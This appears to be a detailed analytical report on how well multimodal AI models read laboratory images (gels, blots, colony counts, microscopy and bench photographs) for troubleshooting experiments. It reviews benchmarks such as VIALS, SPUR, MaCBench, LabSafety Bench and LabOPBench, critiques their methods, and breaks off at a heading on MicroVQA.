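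Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6% on Chartography, GPT-6 Astra 71%, Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%, Claude Fable 5.1 46.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 45%. Even the best model failed more than a quarter of the questions. The 26-point gap between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra suggests that chart reading is still improving quickly.

These results are only indirect evidence about biology papers, because the test also covers financial charts, contour maps and engineering diagrams. A model could do poorly on the financial charts but well on the bar charts and growth curves common in biology papers. Surge AI also designed the test and published the scores itself.

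### Reading a published figure is not troubleshooting

Scientists prepare figures for readers before publishing them. A protein gel in a paper usually has sizes written beside the marker, a name above each lane and an arrow pointing to the protein of interest. The authors have normally chosen a gel that worked and cropped out the parts they did not need.

A student's gel image from a failed experiment is much less helpful than a published figure. The lanes may have no labels, the bands may curve upwards at the edges, and she may not remember which sample she loaded first. A model may correctly tell her that the band in lane 3 is fainter than the one in lane 2, but to explain why, it has to consider the rest of the gel and how she prepared the samples.

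Laurent and colleagues test troubleshooting separately, in ProtocolQA2. An expert puts an error into a laboratory protocol, such as a wrong incubation temperature, and describes the bad result that would follow. The model must identify the error. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 61.6%. GPT-5.2, which leads in all three figure modes, scored 41.6% in one run of the original study and 44.7% in the run listed by Inspect Evals.

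A model that is good at one of the two abilities is therefore not necessarily good at the other, although GPT-5.2 may do better on ProtocolQA2 with other settings. xAI's Grok scores on FigQA and the Virology Capabilities Test also suggest this. LABBench2 doesn't measure how well a model combines the two abilities, because none of its task types pairs a faulty protocol with a picture of the failed result.

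## How well do models read gels, blots, plaque counts and microscopy?

Current models misread most working laboratory images when they have to answer in one pass, without software to enlarge or measure the picture. The best models answered 26.5% of the VIALS questions correctly, while the best reported score without tools on FigQA, which uses published figures, is 79.7%. VIALS questions often require exact counts and measurements, which are hard for models. Models do much better when they only have to identify the direction of a result.

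### How Lau and colleagues built VIALS

Lau and colleagues published VIALS in August 2026. Its 161 tasks come from 31 scientists, of whom 87% had doctoral-level training and 74% had more than six years of research experience in the life sciences industry. For each task, one scientist supplied one or more images, a question and a short answer. A second scientist, and often a third, answered the question without seeing the original answer. Lau and colleagues kept a task only if the answers agreed or the experts reached a consensus afterwards.

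The tasks require close reading. In one, the model must count the outlined cells that lie fully inside the picture, leaving out any that touch the edge. In another, it must rank eight lanes of a Western blot by the amount of one protein and mark ties.

Each model received only the images and the question, and wrote an answer in its own words. Lau and colleagues ran ten models three times on every task and averaged the results. They counted a response as wrong if it was still a refusal or empty after three retries. Such responses made up at most 2.7% of any model's total. Claude Fable 5 has no score because its safety filters blocked most of the questions.

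### Scores on blots and counts

The table shows the eight highest-scoring models. The blot category covers Western blots and protein gels. The counting category includes colony and plaque plates, fluorescence images, blood smears and estimates of how much of a dish the cells cover.

| Model | All tasks | Blots and protein gels | Counting and quantification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 30.4% | 15.9% |
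| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5% | 29.0% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.4% | 30.4% | 20.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 22.6% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.5% | 24.6% | 18.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.9% | 21.7% | 10.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 20.5% | 14.5% | 15.9% |
| GLM-4.6V | 10.8% | 18.8% | 11.6% |

(The overall score for Muse Spark 1.2, a Meta model, is calculated from its scores on the separate image types.)

Each of the two categories has only 23 tasks, or 69 attempts per model. The best score on blots is 21 correct attempts out of 69, and the best score on counting is 15. Chance in the selection of tasks gives these scores a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way, so we can't tell from the table which model reads blots best. Even the overall scores have a margin of about six points. Lau and colleagues' error bars cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks.

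No tested model was reliable on either kind of image, and skill with one kind of image may not carry over to another. Muse Spark 1.2 had the best score on plasmid maps, at 38.1%, but got only two of its 69 counting attempts right.

Lau and colleagues don't report plaque plates separately, so VIALS doesn't show whether models count plaques better or worse than blood cells. The blot category does not list DNA gels. VIALS also lacks results for the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, which did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Surge AI's chart test and may read gels better too.

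### Repeated attempts and confidence

Every model got fewer than 17% of the tasks right three times out of three. Lau and colleagues take this as a sign of unreliability, since a scientist could not count on getting a correct answer again. However, the models tended to get the same tasks right or wrong on each attempt. If a model had an independent 26.5% chance on every attempt, it would get about 60% of the tasks right at least once and only 2% right all three times. Even the best model got only about 40% right at least once.

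The models therefore read some images correctly nearly every time, but on about six tasks in ten they fail all three attempts, so taking the most common answer would not help with those tasks.

Models are also poor at recognising when they have misread an image. In a separate test, Lau and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Even answers rated 4 or 5 were correct at most 30% of the time.

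Among the seven models that gave enough low confidence ratings for a comparison, confident answers were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the rest. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the two best models overall, rated more than 96% of its answers 4 or 5, so its ratings are almost useless for spotting likely errors.

### Where the errors occur

Lau and colleagues sorted the failures into seven classes. The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest share among the ten models.

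| Error class | Example | Share of a model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Counting or quantifying | Reporting five cells when there are six | 28.2–41.8% |
| Choosing the wrong value or feature | Reading lane 4 when the question is about lane 3 | 12.9–26.3% |
| Overlooking evidence | Naming one of two slides that show blood vessels | 12.0–20.7% |
| Misreading a convention | Judging kinship on an evolutionary tree by how close two names are on the page | 14.0–21.8% |
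| Calculating wrongly | Reading a count correctly but mishandling the dilution | 3.8–10.7% |
| Applying the wrong principle | Using the wrong rule for how an enzyme cuts DNA | 2.3–6.4% |
| Inventing a finding | Reporting chemical bonds that are not in the picture | 0–4.3% |

The first four classes account for 83–93% of each model's errors. Lau and colleagues conclude that models fail mainly at reading the image and seldom at the calculation or science that follows.

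Counting errors are the most common type of failure for every model, and they occur well beyond plates of colonies. GPT-5.6 Sol failed at least 134 of the 161 tasks at least once, and 41.8% of its failures, or at least 56, were counting errors. Only 23 tasks are in the counting category, so at least 33 of these errors came from other kinds of image, where a model may have to count bands, atoms or points of contact between molecules.

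The 83–93% figure includes some interpretation errors as well as perception errors. For example, a model may correctly identify every line in a tree diagram but misinterpret how the diagram shows kinship. If errors classed as misread conventions are excluded, the share falls to 64–77%, depending on the model.

Even that estimate is uncertain, because another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assigned the classes without seeing the images. It used only the question, the correct answer and the failed attempt with its reasoning. If a model reports five cells when the correct count is six, it may have missed a faint cell, or it may have detected all six and misjudged one as touching the edge. When the written reasoning doesn't show which error occurred, the classification is a guess.

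Lau and colleagues also told the classifier to avoid general labels such as "raw perception" and to name the missing scientific knowledge instead. Their instructions define a counting error as not knowing which objects to count. The results are therefore good evidence that arithmetic is seldom the main problem, but weaker evidence about whether models fail to see a feature or fail to understand it. But most models scored much higher when they could crop and measure the images, which suggests that seeing is a large part of the difficulty.

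In one published failure, GLM-4.6V was asked which features on a plasmid map were at least 600 base pairs long. It included a type of DNA element because such elements are typically that long, although the map showed otherwise. This kind of error matters particularly for troubleshooting, because the useful evidence in a failed experiment is often the part of the image that differs from what is typical. A model that fills in the usual result could miss the fault and explain why everything looks normal.

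### How fair is the comparison with scientists?

Lau and colleagues say scientists in the relevant fields find these tasks straightforward, but they do not report a separate accuracy for experts, and their method of selecting tasks makes that accuracy hard to infer. Suppose contributors wrote 200 questions, and a second expert gave the same answer as the question's author on 150 of them. If only those 150 stayed in the test, experts would appear to be 100% accurate, although they had agreed on 75% of the original questions. To get an expert baseline, new scientists would have to answer the finished set.

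Two or more qualified people could agree on the answer to each retained question, in some cases after discussion. The images therefore probably contain enough information to answer the questions, and an unreadable image is usually not the reason a model fails.

Experts took 16 minutes per task on average, including time spent writing a detailed justification. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that scientists can do the tasks quickly just by looking. In 16 minutes, a person can enlarge a photograph, tick off each colony and check the total. A fairer comparison would give people and models similar time and the same tools.

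Some answers also require more precision than a quick look provides. In the eight-lane blot task, four of the ten models said that lanes 1 and 3 were equal. The correct answer ranks lane 3 higher. To support this, Lau and colleagues cite a 5% difference in densitometry, which uses software to measure how dark each band is. Many scientists would hesitate to draw a conclusion from such a small difference on one blot, because repeat blots often vary by more.

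A count that is off by one is also marked wrong, unless the experts set an acceptable range. Suppose a model has a 98% chance of spotting each of the 60 plaques on a plate. On average it misses 1.2 plaques, an error of 2%, which is much smaller than the variation between repeat plates. Yet it gets the exact total only 30% of the time (0.98⁶⁰). If a model scores near 20% on counting tasks, many of its wrong answers may therefore be accurate enough for lab work. Lau and colleagues do not report how far off the wrong counts were, or how many tasks allowed a range.

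VIALS also does not consist entirely of working images. Lau and colleagues used unpublished experimental data, but they also took some images from open-access papers and generated some blots with software. Experts checked that the generated blots looked realistic, but these could still lack the scratches, bubbles and uneven background that make real blots hard to read, or show less variety in them. In a blind survey, scientists judged that 63% of the VIALS images looked like professional work, compared with 22% of the biology and chemistry images in Humanity's Last Exam, a general academic test. VIALS is clearly closer to laboratory practice, but more than a third of its images did not clearly pass as professional work.

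Lau and colleagues work for Handshake AI, which Semafor's *Wanted* describes as a data company whose network of professionals, including chemists, supplies material for training AI. The company has a commercial interest in the result, because a finding that models lack expert skill helps sell that service. This is a reason for more caution about the broader claims of how easily scientists solve the tasks. It doesn't make the scores wrong, and other researchers can check them because the 161 tasks are public.

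### Experimental images with many panels

*Decoding Scientific Experimental Images* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models read blots, stained cells and charts that appear together in one published figure. Its benchmark, SPUR, has 4,264 multiple-choice questions about 1,084 images from biomedical papers. The images average 14.3 panels each because the benchmark excludes any with six or fewer.

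GPT-4o generated 7,608 candidate questions from templates written by domain experts. Ding and colleagues removed those that GPT-4o could often answer from the text alone. Specialists then rejected others, mainly because they contained factual errors or did not fit the intended task.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest of the 20 models, at 60.6%. The sample questions have five options, so blind guessing would give 20%. A model that knew about 51% of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to score 60.6%. All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

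Its results varied greatly with the type of question:

| What the question asks | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|
| Read an amount or a difference within a panel | 61.3% |
| Describe the shape or structure of stained cells and tissue | 67.7% |
| Match a panel to its experimental condition | 59.7% |
| Compare trends across similar panels | 51.0% |
| Combine different kinds of panel, such as a blot and a stain | 59.2% |
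| Draw a conclusion about direction | 90.3% |
| Draw a conclusion about size | 58.9% |

Every model scored 13 to 31 percentage points lower on conclusions about the size of an effect, such as that a treatment increases a protein by 50%, than on conclusions about its direction, such as that the treatment increases the protein.

Accuracy also fell when a question involved more relations between panels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 60.7% of questions correctly when the options covered one relation, but only 34.0%, not far above guessing, when they covered four. This matters for troubleshooting because a scientist often has to compare a failed sample with several controls to find the cause.

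Models did better on questions that combined a blot with a stain than on questions that compared similar panels. Ding and colleagues explain that different experiments in a paper usually support the same conclusion, while similar panels often show varied trends. A model that defaults to answering that the experiments agree will therefore often be right. That default is much less reliable for a student's notebook, where two methods may disagree because one of them failed.

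The 90.3% for direction may also overstate how well the model reads panels, since the same model got fewer than two thirds of the single-panel questions right. Some conclusions may depend only on obvious features, such as a band that disappears. For others, the model may know enough biology to pick a plausible option without reading the panels closely.

A single score for microscopy can obscure large differences between types of image. On SPUR's stained images, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 67.2% for structures inside cells, 66.9% for cells, 61.1% for tissue and 53.7% for microorganisms. Microorganisms were the hardest type for seven of the eight proprietary models. The exception was GPT-4o, which did best on microorganisms, at 57.0%, and worst on whole cells, at 39.7%.

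Ding and colleagues conclude that models fall far short of experts, but they report no human score on the same questions. Judging by their published examples, a careful scientist might lose some marks. One question concerns stem cells from two strains of mice, stained to show whether they have matured into other cell types. The correct option is that mature cells stain more strongly than immature ones in both strains. Another option, that mature cells from one strain stain more strongly than immature cells from the other, is marked wrong even though, according to the explanation provided, the stain does appear stronger.

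A sample question about a Western blot has the opposite weakness, because a biologist would probably choose the correct option before looking at the blot. That option says that GAPDH is steady across all the samples and can serve as the comparison protein, and scientists routinely use GAPDH for this purpose.

### A ten-question pilot

Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026), in *BioEVAL*, report a much higher figure for image questions, 80%, but it comes from only ten questions. Four models each answered eight correctly, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. A score of eight out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Ye and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models.

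The questions cover protein gels, DNA gels, growth curves and a photograph of cultured cells, with four options each. Some options are easy to rule out from the wording. The cell-culture question states that the image shows attached cells near the end of their growth phase, which contradicts two wrong options, one describing the culture as in very early growth and the other describing the flask as having no attached cells. A model can discard both without seeing the image, leaving a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

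Another question shows how widely spaced options can hide a misreading. It displays curves from quantitative PCR, which copies DNA in cycles and records when the signal becomes detectable. The DNA roughly doubles in each cycle, so a sample that appears six cycles earlier started with 2⁶, or 64, times as much. The options are 4, 8, 64 and 256. A model that misreads the gap as five cycles gets 32, which is not an option, and will probably choose 64 because it is only one doubling away. In an open-response test, it would answer 32 and be marked wrong.

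### Why do models score higher on published figures?

The answer format explains part of the difference, because a model can misread an image and still pick the right option, as in the PCR question. The format matters even more for the eight-lane blot, where one wrong tie makes the whole ranking wrong. A multiple-choice version would let the model pick the closest of four rankings.

Requiring free-text answers can't account for the whole gap. FigQA2 also requires them, and GPT-5.2 scored 56.4% on its published figures without tools, more than twice the score of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol on VIALS.

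Labels on published gels probably explain some of the rest, because they let a model read part of the answer as text. Published images can still be hard, though. SPUR takes all its figures from papers, and the best model still failed about 40% of its multiple-choice questions.

Accuracy drops most clearly when a question requires counting or measuring. On SPUR, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 31 points lower on questions about size than on questions about direction. Both sets use the same kinds of published image and the same multiple-choice format, so neither explains the drop, though the sets may differ in other ways. *A Pathway to General-Purpose Scientific AI* (2026) summarises similar findings from chemistry and materials science. Models extracted numbers well when they could read them directly, but did much worse when a question required spatial reasoning or several steps. When they converted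 scatter plots into tables, they made more mistakes as the plots became denser.

Troubleshooting can require either kind of reading. If a student's protein gel is blank, a model only has to notice that there are no bands before it suggests checking the stain or whether she loaded the samples. If she suspects that a tenth of the protein has broken down, the model has to find a faint second band and compare its strength with the main one. Evidence from VIALS and SPUR suggests that current models are much more likely to help with the blank gel.

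## How well do models judge photographs of equipment and bench work?

Models name laboratory equipment in photographs fairly reliably, but they are much worse at noticing what is wrong with it. In one test, 2024 models averaged 77% on naming equipment and 33% on judging safety. Later models are better at spotting hazards in computer-generated scenes, but even the best score below 50% on open-ended questions about real chemistry experiments. Very little of the evidence comes from biology bench work.

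### What makes a bench photograph hard to read

A photograph of a bench usually has no built-in scale like the marker lane on a gel or the axes on a chart. The photographer chooses the angle and lighting, glare can hide a dial, and one object can block another.

The camera angle alone can cause a wrong reading. Suppose a student photographs a 100 mL measuring cylinder from above, with the camera tilted down by 20°. The cylinder has an inner radius of 14 mm, and each millilitre takes up 1.6 mm of its height. The line of sight to the middle of the liquid's surface crosses the scale on the front wall about 5 mm too high (14 mm × tan 20°). The level therefore looks about 3 mL higher than it is, and a model that reads the scale perfectly will still report the wrong volume.

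Some readings depend on a detail elsewhere in the photograph. On a common type of pipette, the digits 1-0-0 mean 10 microlitres if the pipette holds up to 20, and 100 microlitres if it holds up to 200. A model that reads the dial correctly but misses the size marked on the plunger will be wrong by a factor of ten.

The fault can also be a missing part, such as a tube needed to balance a centrifuge. A centrifuge spins tubes in a rotor, and their weights have to balance. In a rotor with 24 places, a tube in place 1 balances with an equal tube in place 13, directly opposite. A tube in place 12 instead would be only 15° off, and in a photograph taken from a low angle, the rim may hide that side of the rotor completely. Checking for opposite pairs isn't enough, because three equal tubes in places 1, 9 and 17 also balance.

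Naming a centrifuge, noticing that its rotor is unbalanced, and explaining that the machine will shake and may be damaged are separate abilities. A model trained on many centrifuge manuals can explain the danger of an unbalanced rotor but still fail to recognize one in a photograph.

### Equipment and safety questions in MaCBench

Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research*, introduced MaCBench, a set of 1,155 image questions. Three of its tasks use laboratory pictures: naming glassware and other equipment (25 questions), judging whether a scene follows safety rules and good practice (38), and comparing pictures to decide which practices are correct (17).

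| Who answered | Naming equipment | Judging safety | Comparing pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27% | 11% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 28% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 55% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 25% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 53% | 24% | 47% |

Models score higher on naming equipment than on judging safety partly because of the question format, which makes the equipment questions easier to guess. After subtracting the guessing score, the models average 50 points on equipment and 22 on safety. The individual scores are rough, since the margin of error with 38 questions is about 15 points either way. Step-by-step guidance raised the average safety score only from 33% to 35%.

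Alampara and colleagues conclude that models cannot fill the gaps in tacit knowledge that biosafety researchers worry about. Their test is weak evidence for this because its questions cover safe practice in a chemistry laboratory rather than failed biology experiments, and all four models tested are now old.

MaCBench also compares how models do with the same information as an image and as text, though not for laboratory photographs. Alampara and colleagues report better results with text on every such task. In one, models had to find the highest peak in an X-ray diffraction pattern, a chart whose peaks reveal how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. Average accuracy was 74% from the image and 100% from a list of values. Most of that gain came from the weakest model, Llama, which rose from 30% to 100%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered every question correctly in both formats.

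For tables, average accuracy rose from 53% with images to 72% with text, but the score for random guessing rose from 29% to 63%, so the models' lead over guessing shrank from 24 points to 9. The results for identifying a crystal's type from its diffraction pattern support the claim better, because accuracy rose from 38% to 56% while guessing rose only from 25% to 35%.

### How LabSafety Bench made its image questions

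*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has 765 multiple-choice questions about safety in biology, chemistry and physics laboratories, and 133 of them include an image. The researchers took 62 of the image questions from university safety courses and adapted the other 71 from their own text questions. For each adapted question, GPT-4o picked out something a picture could show, such as a piece of equipment. The researchers then found a clear image of it and rewrote the question so the text no longer named it.

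GPT-4o scored highest on both kinds of question, with 85.0% on the image questions (113 of 133) and 86.6% on the text questions (547 of 632). The difference could easily be due to chance. The similar scores don't prove that GPT-4o reads images as well as text, because the two sets contain different questions and the image questions may be easier.

People with laboratory experience averaged 65.5% and the best scored 83%, but they had to answer from memory. Zhou and colleagues expect that experts who could look things up would get nearly everything right. The tests mixed 80 text questions with 20 image questions, so the average is weak evidence of how well people read the pictures.

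GPT-4o's score of 85% is far above the 25% it got on MaCBench's safety questions, and the choice of images probably explains much of the gap. Zhou and colleagues looked for images that were unambiguous and free of distractions. In *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) object that these images are far from realistic, that they mainly test whether a model recognises laboratory signs, and that the questions tell the model where to look.

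Two of the published examples support this objection. One shows a fume hood, a ventilated cabinet with a sliding front window called a sash, and asks what is wrong with the sash, so the model doesn't have to find the faulty part. One option says the sash is above its tested height and could let vapours escape. A model may choose this option only because that is the usual danger.

The other example shows liquid nitrogen and asks which danger does *not* apply to the substance pictured. The options are frostbite from cold gas, a ruptured cylinder, suffocation as the gas displaces oxygen, and fire. The first three describe a cold, pressurised gas, so a model could pick fire without the picture, even though experts had checked that the images were necessary.

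In a third example, GPT-4o correctly recognised the warning sign for a hot surface and chose insulating gloves as the most important precaution. The answer in the key is to keep flammable materials away, but a safety officer could reasonably defend GPT-4o's choice.

These questions mostly test whether a model can name an object and knows its dangers. Zhou and colleagues test other abilities with 404 text-only scenarios. The best model scored 67.9% at listing the dangers in a scenario, and a different model scored 85.9% at predicting the result of a given unsafe action. Models also identified common hazards (70.3% on average) more often than mistakes people might make with the equipment (52.9%). So even without images, models were worse at identifying what could go wrong than at explaining the consequences of a known mistake.

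### The same scene in a picture and in words

Chakraborty and colleagues used these scenarios to test whether models notice hazards in pictures. GPT-5 turned each scenario into a short structured description of the main objects, their condition and their positions, such as an open bottle near a flame. An image generator then drew each scene, because staging real hazards would be dangerous. The set has 1,207 images of 362 scenes.

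Models used the image, the description or both to decide whether each scene was hazardous. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a model misses hazards or flags safe scenes. The descriptions in this comparison omit explicit labels such as "flammable".

| Model | Image | Description | Both | Biology: image | Biology: description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
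| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

About 37% of the set is hazardous, so a model that called everything hazardous would score 0.54. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3 scored only slightly higher than that when given images alone. Claude scored 0.95 on the biology descriptions, but that score covers only about half of them because its other answers were in an unusable format.

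All four models did slightly worse with the image and description together than with the description alone. The picture added nothing when the text already listed the objects that mattered, and only those, along with their condition. But a student who hasn't noticed that a centrifuge tube has no counterbalance won't mention it in her description, and the model can then detect the problem only from the photograph.

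The size of the gap between images and descriptions is uncertain. The researchers took the correct answers from the original text, so if the generator drew a hazard wrongly, a model that described the image accurately would lose marks. To prevent this, they kept only the images that Gemini 3 Pro approved, but it agreed with human reviewers only 63.2% of the time. It rejected some valid images, including one of torn gloves and one of a chemical spill. The final set therefore probably contains too few small faults, and it favours Gemini 3 Pro because that model had already approved every image.

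GPT-5.2 Pro, which the researchers also tried as a checker, made a different kind of mistake. It recognised biohazard waste containers but treated any scene with one as hazardous, although such containers are dangerous only when people store or use them wrongly.

The researchers also collected 21 real photographs, 13 of which show hazards. Three small models, with at most about two billion parameters, each spotted only one of the 13 before further training. Much larger models may do better.

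### Questions from real chemistry experiments

A photograph is most useful for troubleshooting if it helps the model decide what to do next. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 756 open-response questions from organic chemistry and materials science. Experienced researchers wrote the questions from original laboratory records, which include photographs, instrument screens, spectra and microscope images. A question may ask about the state of the experiment, the cause of a problem or what the chemist should do.

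Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the eight models, at 45.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 43.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 41.9%. The lowest score was 28.8%. Each answer earns up to three points, so these percentages include partial credit and are not the share of questions a model got completely right.

People also found the questions hard. On a subset of 100 questions, five PhD-level chemists averaged 45.9% and five undergraduates averaged 31.0%, compared with 43.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. The best models did about as well as the PhD-level chemists, since a two-point difference means little with so few participants.

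Models scored lowest, averaging 34.9%, on questions about what chemists do after a reaction, such as separating and purifying the product. Li and colleagues explain that these questions often require a model to connect what it sees with the earlier steps. Plasmid preparation has the same difficulty, because the correct advice depends on which tube the photograph shows. White clumps of protein and other debris should appear when a scientist breaks open bacteria and neutralises the mixture, but similar clumps in the final tube of purified DNA suggest that some of the debris has carried over.

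Experts who examined the three best models' answers found that the models mainly made two types of error. They misread the evidence, or they made decisions that conflicted with it. Reading images more accurately would therefore not fix all the failures. The images affected the answers, since average scores fell from 37.5% to 19.3% when the researchers paired questions with the wrong images, though part of that drop may have occurred because the wrong images misled the models.

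The main LabOPBench scores are grouped by stage of work, so they don't show how well models read photographs compared with spectra. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked all the answers, including their own. Two experts re-marked about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's answers, and their averages for each category were within 1.4 points of the automatic marks. This supports Claude's score, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may still have marked their own answers too high.

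SGI-Bench, which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory introduced in *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025), covers ten scientific fields. Its experimental-reasoning task asks models to interpret results from images and text. Models did better at recognising features and explaining causes than at making comparisons. This weakness would matter at the bench, where scientists often find a fault by comparing a failed set-up with one that worked. The best overall score was about 30 out of 100, but that score also includes literature research, new ideas and experiment planning, so it doesn't show how well models read photographs.

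### What is missing for biology

None of these tests reports how often a model can find the cause of a failed biology experiment from a photograph of the bench. MaCBench and LabOPBench cover chemistry and materials science. The biology scenes that Chakraborty and colleagues tested are computer-generated, and VIALS has no category for equipment.

Safety scores are a poor measure of how well a model spots experimental faults, because hazards and faults don't always occur together. A student without eye protection may still get a perfect result. A model trained to look for missing goggles and spills could be good at spotting hazards but miss swapped leads on a gel tank, which can ruin a run without endangering anyone.

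A direct test would use pairs of photographs of the same biology bench, identical except for one fault. The model might be given a protocol that calls for 10 microlitres, with one photograph showing a pipette set to 10 and the other showing it set to 100. It would get no credit for naming the pipette. It would have to report the wrong setting in one photograph and no fault in the other, so it could not score well by always suggesting a common mistake.

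## How much of a troubleshooting score depends on the image?

A model can earn much of its score on an image test from the written description, the answer options and its knowledge of biology. GPT-4o correctly answered 93% of the questions in an early version of one microscopy test without seeing the images. For virology, developers usually report a score for the whole test or for its text questions alone, and neither score measures what the images add.

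### Running the same model with and without the image

An image removal test is the most direct way to measure how much a score depends on the images. Researchers give one model the same questions with and without the images and compare the scores. The model's knowledge and reasoning ability stay the same, so the difference comes from the images and chance.

Suppose a model answers 44% of questions correctly, or about 142 of 322, on a test with the same make-up as the original Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 221 image questions and 101 text questions. If it gets half of the text questions right, or about 51, it must get about 91 of the 221 image questions right, or 41%. The researchers then remove the images, and the model gets 66 of those 221 questions right.

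| Questions | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 142 of 322 | 44% |
| Text questions | 51 of 101 | 50% |
| Image questions, with images | 91 of 221 | 41% |
| Image questions, without images | 66 of 221 | 30% |
| Whole test, without images | 117 of 322 | 36% |

The images add 25 correct answers, which raises this model's score by about 11 percentage points on the image questions and 8 on the whole test. Without any images, it would still score 36%, well above the 22.1% that virologists averaged on the real test.

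The nine-point gap between the text questions and the image questions doesn't measure how the images affect scores, because the two groups contain different questions and the image questions might cover harder topics. Experts' scores are a rough check on this. Reflection AI gives an expert score of 21.1% on the text questions in the newer edition of the VCT, close to the 22.1% on the whole original test. The two kinds of question may therefore be about equally hard for people, although SecureBio changed the questions between editions.

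All of these figures are subject to chance. A score of 41% on 221 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so a different set of similar questions could easily give a result 6 points higher or lower. The error on the 11-point gain depends on how many answers changed. Suppose 40 answers went from wrong to right when the images were added, and 15 went from right to wrong. The net gain would be 25 questions, or 11 points, with a 95% range of about 5 to 18 points. Using the same questions in both runs makes this comparison more precise. With a separate set of 221 questions for the run without images, the range would be about 2 to 20 points.

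The 15 answers that got worse may include cases where the image misled the model. In the example of the phage plate with no plaques, a model given only the text may correctly identify the week-old bacterial culture as the problem. Given the photograph as well, it may mistake glare on the dish for plaques and conclude that the culture was fine.

The way researchers remove the image also affects the result. If a question still refers to "the photograph below", the model may say it can't see one and not choose an answer, which counts as wrong. Suppose this happens on 30 questions, 10 of which the model could have answered correctly from the text. Its score without images should then have been 34%, and the images add 7 points instead of 11. Researchers can reduce this problem by telling the model that the image is missing and asking for its best answer.

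LabOPBench replaced the original image with an unrelated one. This is a different test from removing the image, because a misleading picture can lower the score below what a model would get from the text alone.

### Replacing the image with a description

An image removal test does not explain why the gain was only 11 points. The model in the example missed 155 questions without the images and still missed 130 with them. On those 130, it may have misread the image, or it may have read the image correctly but misinterpreted the result.

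Researchers can separate these explanations by replacing each image with an accurate written description. If the score rose from 41% to 56%, the model would be answering 33 more questions correctly, so it must have had the knowledge to answer them but failed to get the information from the images. If the score stayed at 41%, more accurate image reading would probably not help, and the model would need to know more about troubleshooting.

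The difference between a model's scores with the image and with a written description depends heavily on what the description includes. Suppose a student's protein gel shows the expected band and several faint ones below it. If the writer calls the faint bands "degradation products" instead of just describing their position, the model receives an interpretation as well as an observation. That gives away the answer if the question is why the protein has lost its activity. Even a neutral description directs the model to the faint bands. With the full image, the model also has to decide whether a scratch, an uneven background and seven other lanes matter.

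A description can also leave out evidence needed for the diagnosis. If the writer thinks the fault lies in the sample, she may not mention that the bands curve upwards at the edges, which can mean that the gel overheated. To guard against this, someone who doesn't know the answer can describe the image, but that person may not know which details are relevant.

The same caution applies to MaCBench's comparisons and to the laboratory scenes that Chakraborty and colleagues tested, where models did better with text. The relevant evidence had already been selected for the text, so the performance gap between images and text reflects the difficulty of finding that evidence as well as seeing it.

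### Comparing a vision-language model with a text-only model

Comparing a vision-language model with a text-only model does not isolate the effect of images, because the two models also differ in size, training data and reasoning ability. These differences can easily outweigh that effect.

For its *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Meta ran four models on the 101 text-only questions from the VCT, so none of the models saw an image.

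| Model | Score on the text questions | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.7% | ±8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.3% | ±7.4 points |
| Qwen3-Coder | 25.7% | ±8.0 points |
| Code World Model | 23.8% | ±6.2 points |

The vision-language model Llama 4 Maverick scored 57.1% on SPUR, Ding and colleagues' test of multi-panel figures, slightly better than GPT-4o's 54.0%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b can't take images, yet it beat Maverick by 13 points on the virology text questions.

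Suppose both models answer the 221 image questions. Maverick scores 20% from the text alone and 30% with the images. The text-only model has more virology knowledge and scores 30% from the text alone. Someone who compares only the two 30% scores will conclude that the images don't help, although they raised Maverick's score by half. On the whole test, the text-only model scores 33% and Maverick scores 29%.

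Comparing models that take images with text-only models can also overstate how much the images matter. On OpenAI's Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology test, o3, which takes images, scored higher than the text-only gpt-oss models. But o3 also had the highest score on two other OpenAI tests that describe a faulty protocol and its result in words. Its lead on the virology test may therefore come from better reasoning or more knowledge of laboratory work.

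Researchers can try to correct for such differences by also comparing the models' scores on the text questions. If one model leads by 5 points on the text questions and by 15 on the image questions, vision might account for the other 10. This assumes that its general advantage is the same on both groups of questions, which may not be true. The estimate is also imprecise because it combines four scores, two of them on only 101 questions. If their errors are independent, the margin of error is about 16 points either way. An image removal test on a single model gives a far better estimate with less work.

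### How MicroVQA found its text shortcuts

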